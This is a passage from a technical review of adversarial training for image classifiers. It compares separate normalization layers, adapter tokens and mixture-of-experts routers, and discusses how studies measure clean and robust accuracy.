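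|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |

The gains were larger on unusual images. For EfficientNet-B7, a larger and more accurate network, AdvProp raised accuracy from 37.7% to 44.7% on a collection of difficult, unmodified photographs. The shared filters apparently learned something from the attacked images that also helped with clean ones. But AdvProp needs much more computation than ordinary training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that AdvProp's accuracy fell sharply, to 66.8%, when training was shortened enough to offset the extra computation.

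Xie and colleagues also passed clean images through the auxiliary layers instead of the main ones. Accuracy was 3.4 points lower in the smallest EfficientNet and 1.9 points lower in EfficientNet-B7. They suggest that larger networks represent clean and adversarial images more similarly. Cianfarani and colleagues compared activations directly and found that wider robust networks separated the two more. The studies used different measures and different training, so neither settles how network size affects any such separation.

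### Statistics or learned parameters?

Duplicating a batch normalization layer duplicates both its statistics and its learned scale and shift. In *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) duplicated only the scales and shifts in a ResNet-50, and the network was as robust with shared statistics as with fully separate layers. When clean and adversarial images also shared the scales and shifts, robust accuracy fell to almost zero, even with group normalization. Xie and Yuille reported a better result with group normalization, which Rebuffi and colleagues attribute to a weaker attack that aimed for a random class instead of any wrong class.

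Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, tested the two parts of the layer separately. They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with equal weight on clean and PGD images. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack:

| What is separate | Set used at test time | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
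| Nothing | – | 88.1% / 7.0% | 93.7% / 0.5% |
| Statistics, scale and shift | Adversarial | 82.8% / 46.2% | 61.8% / 23.1% |
| Statistics, scale and shift | Clean | 94.9% / 0.1% | 94.2% / 0.0% |
| Scale and shift only | Adversarial | 81.9% / 44.6% | 60.0% / 23.4% |
| Scale and shift only | Clean | 94.7% / 0.0% | 94.3% / 0.0% |
| Statistics only | Adversarial | 85.5% / 43.0% | 55.9% / 10.6% |
| Statistics only | Clean | 89.2% / 43.0% | 86.4% / 0.0% |

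Separate scales and shifts reproduce nearly the whole effect at both perturbation budgets. Separate statistics also greatly improve robustness at 8/255, but the network is then equally robust with either set of statistics, so it has not split into a clean mode and a robust mode.

The statistics can do part of the job because all four values are fixed at test time, so the layer computes $az + b$, where

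$$a = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}, \qquad b = \beta - \frac{\gamma\mu}{\sigma}$$

Normalizing clean and adversarial images with separate statistics, $\mu$ and $\sigma$, makes the network apply a different function to each type of image, even when $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the same. Training can adjust $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to suit a task, but $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are computed from the activations.

Zhang and colleagues then swapped the statistics during training, normalizing adversarial images with clean statistics and clean images with adversarial ones. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255 was 22.4%, compared with 22.5% for the usual arrangement. The similar accuracy is hard to reconcile with the two-domain hypothesis, because each kind of image had the wrong statistics throughout training.

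Xie and Yuille had supported their hypothesis with a plot in which clean and adversarial images had clearly different statistics. Zhang and colleagues found that this comparison was flawed because earlier layers had applied different scales and shifts to the two kinds of image, which changed the activations reaching later layers. When both kinds had the same scales and shifts, their statistics were nearly the same. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) also reports different statistics, but it compares a clean-trained network with an adversarially trained one, so the different weights could explain the difference.

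Zhang and colleagues also tested random noise as a control, which most studies of activation paths don't do. In a ResNet18 trained on clean images, random noise of 16/255 shifted the means and variances of single channels about as much as an attack of the same size. But the network classified 86.6% of the noisy images correctly and none of the attacked ones. The shift therefore isn't specific to attacks. A difference in the direction of the activity could still be missing from these statistics, so the result doesn't prove that the network processes noisy and attacked images alike.

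Zhang and colleagues propose that the network faces two tasks rather than two domains, since the shared weights have to serve both clean accuracy and robustness, and these goals conflict. They tested this by sharing all the normalization layers and duplicating only the final linear classifier. One classifier had 91.4% accuracy on clean inputs and 1.3% under AutoAttack at 16/255, and the other had 60.7% and 16.5%. Duplicating only the classifier thus produces a similar but weaker pair of modes.

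They also trained a network with no duplicated parts and penalised differences between its predictions on clean and attacked versions of each image, much as TRADES does. This network reached 68.9% accuracy on clean images and 23.6% under AutoAttack, slightly higher on both than the network with separate normalisation in its robust mode. The penalty seems to reduce the conflict between learning to classify clean and attacked images without needing separate components.

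The statistics still matter to some extent. With a single scale and shift per channel, a version with group normalization kept 14.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255, compared with 0.5% for batch normalization. But its clean accuracy was lower (81.9% versus 93.7%), so the gain may only reflect a different balance between clean and adversarial accuracy.

### A switch of 768 numbers

Rebuffi and colleagues looked for the smallest set of separate parameters that would work. They call such parameters adapters, a term for small modules that adjust a shared network to a particular task. Their main network was a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. It has a classification token, a learned vector of 768 numbers that enters the network alongside the image patches and influences how the later layers process them. The researchers trained one token on clean images and another on attacked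 ones, while all the other weights learned from both. The results on ImageNet, under a 40-step PGD attack with a budget of 4/255, were:

| Training | Extra parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0 | 82.6% | 0% |
| Adversarial images | 0 | 76.9% | 56.2% |
| Both, everything shared | 0 | 82.4% | 0% |
| Both, separate tokens, clean mode | 768 | 83.6% | 0.01% |
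| Both, separate tokens, robust mode | 768 | 77.7% | 49.9% |
| Both, separate scales and shifts, clean mode | 38,000 | 83.6% | 0% |
| Both, separate scales and shifts, robust mode | 38,000 | 77.7% | 50.0% |

Swapping the token, which holds fewer than one in 100,000 of the parameters, turns a network with no robustness into a fairly robust one. So few parameters can't contain a second image classifier, so the features for both modes must be in the shared weights, and the token changes how the network uses them.

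Ablation studies could therefore mistake a shared computation for separate pathways. If a researcher damaged such a token in a trained network, robust accuracy might collapse while clean accuracy survived, even though nearly all the computation was shared. Other small components with selective effects, like the channel that He and colleagues removed after catastrophic overfitting, might also control or influence a shared computation.

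The shared weights also differ from those of an ordinary or an adversarially trained network. When Rebuffi and colleagues weighted the clean and adversarial losses similarly, the filters that first process the image patches looked new rather than like a blend of the two usual kinds. However, a separate token doesn't make up for a weak attack during training. Training with either of two single-step methods gave 0% robust accuracy in the robust mode, and the researchers suspect catastrophic overfitting was the cause.

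### Does a shared network build its own switch?

In all these designs, the training procedure labels each image as clean or attacked and sends it through the matching components. The gains show that this division can be useful and that it needs very few separate parts. They don't show that networks normally divide themselves, because a network without such components would have to learn to distinguish clean from attacked images without this routing.

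Separate normalization layers can also help with images altered in ways other than attacks. Xie and colleagues added a third set of layers for clean images altered by a standard augmentation method, which includes rotation and shearing. This raised the accuracy of the smallest EfficientNet from 77.6% to 77.9%. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) used separate layers for simple and complex augmentations, rather than for clean and attacked images, and found that a single set gave much worse results. Separate layers may help whenever two sets of training images would change the weights in different directions.

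Networks that use all the same components for clean and attacked images provide better evidence about whether a split arises naturally than networks given separate components. Half of the training loss for Rebuffi and colleagues' transformer came from attacked images, which should have favored a robust mode, but the model ended with 0% robust accuracy.

The results for Zhang and colleagues' shared ResNet18 are more ambiguous. At 16/255, its clean accuracy (93.7%) was close to that of the clean mode in the network with separate layers, and its accuracy under ten-step PGD (29.9%) was close to that of the robust mode (31.7%). Its accuracy fell to 0.5% under AutoAttack. A network that had learned to recognise PGD perturbations and switch modes would produce this pattern, because a different attack could avoid triggering the switch. Gradient masking would produce it too, and the study didn't look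 for a switch inside the network.

### Who decides which route to use?

If the right mode were always selected, Rebuffi and colleagues' transformer would correctly classify 83.6% of clean images and 49.9% of attacked ones, a combination that neither mode achieves alone. But *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* points out that there is no oracle to identify which test images are adversarial.

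A network could include a router $r$ that picks the clean or the robust mode for each image. Its prediction would then be safe only if

$$f_{r(x+\delta)}(x+\delta) = y \quad \text{for every } \delta \in \mathcal{S}$$

For almost every image, some allowed perturbation causes the clean mode to misclassify it. The router must therefore detect every such perturbation, because an attacker needs only one that it misses. Detectors based on activation paths face the same requirement, and an attacker can include the router in the attack objective just as easily as one of these detectors.

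Several designs avoid choosing between clean and adversarial normalization layers for each test image. AdvProp always uses the clean layers and gives up robustness. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) separates the layers only during training and uses the adversarial ones for all test images. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* omits the layers, although Rebuffi and colleagues report that this reduces robustness to stronger attacks.

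Rebuffi and colleagues themselves blend the two tokens into one:

$$\phi = \beta\,\phi_{\text{clean}} + (1-\beta)\,\phi_{\text{adv}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the clean token's share of the blend, not a normalization shift. As $\beta$ moves from 1 to 0, the network gradually loses clean accuracy and gains robustness, so no blend gives the best of both modes. When the researchers blended the weights of two independently trained networks, clean and robust accuracy both dropped immediately. Blending the tokens probably works because the two modes already share almost all of the network.

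### Routing between experts

A mixture of experts has a built-in router. It consists of several subnetworks, called experts, and a router that gives each expert $f_i$ a weight $a_i(x)$ for the current image:

$$F(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, f_i(x)$$

Often only the one or two experts with the largest weights run at all. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, attacked the parts of such a network separately. They used four ResNet18 experts on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. To attack the router, they searched for a perturbation that would change the weights while the experts still saw the clean image. They then gave the perturbed image to the complete network. The attack on the experts did the reverse. Accuracy under 50-step PGD was:

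| Training | No attack | Attack on everything | Attack on experts | Attack on router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 52.5% | 3.1% | 54.7% |
| Adversarial | 79.1% | 53.7% | 73.9% | 78.9% |
| Adversarial, with a penalty for a second expert | 77.8% | 69.1% | 75.7% | 72.3% |

The researchers conclude that experts are more vulnerable than routers, but perturbations aimed only at the ordinary network's router still lowered accuracy by 37 points.

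The figures for the attack on everything are not reliable as a worst case. That attack has the same budget as the attack on the experts and could have found the same perturbations, but it left the ordinary network with 52.5% accuracy, compared with 3.1% under the attack on the experts. The ordinary network's true robust accuracy is therefore at most 3.1%, and the 69.1% in the last row may also be too high. The attack on everything may be weaker because PGD gets no useful gradient when the router suddenly switches experts.

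Attacks can also change the route during training. Between epochs 80 and 90 of adversarial training, clean accuracy dropped by more than 20 points and robust accuracy by more than 10. Zhang, Xu and colleagues attribute this to the router, which had begun sending attacked images to a different, less robust expert. They made training more stable by adding a penalty that makes the expert with the second-largest weight give similar outputs for clean and attacked versions of an image. In effect, the penalty makes the experts more alike in robustness, so a change of route does less damage.

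They also combined an ordinary mixture of experts with a robust one in fixed proportions, 30% and 70%, so that no router has to choose between them. Stronger and differently aimed attacks gave much lower accuracy:

| How the two halves were trained | No attack | PGD on both | AutoAttack on both | AutoAttack on the ordinary half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 89.8% | 67.8% | 33.6% | 14.3% |
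| Jointly | 92.3% | 74.6% | 54.6% | 45.6% |

The lowest figure in each row is an upper limit on robust accuracy, so the combination withstands at most 14% of attacks when the halves are trained separately and 46% when they are trained jointly. The ordinary half has less than a third of the weight, but it can still make the combined prediction wrong because it may assign much higher confidence to wrong answers than the robust half assigns to right ones.

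A router can also be trained explicitly to detect attacks. *Backdoor or Manipulation?* (2025) describes such a router for graph networks, which classify linked items, called nodes. Robust and non-robust experts tend to disagree about perturbed nodes, so the method treats strong disagreement as a sign of tampering and trains the router to rely more on the robust experts for those nodes. An attack that keeps the experts in agreement might go undetected.

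In *Robust Experts* (2025), Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues let the router learn how to divide images among experts. They replaced single blocks of ResNets for CIFAR-100 with groups of experts and trained the networks on images attacked with PGD. One such layer near the end of the network improved robustness to PGD and to a version that sets its step size automatically. One of the losses meant to spread images evenly failed to do so, and the router sent most images to a few experts. Those experts received most of the adversarial training, and some of them were more robust when used alone than the complete network with its router. Pavlitska and colleagues describe them as robust subpaths that emerge through specialization, but they arose because training was uneven, not because the router had learned to separate attacked images from clean ones.
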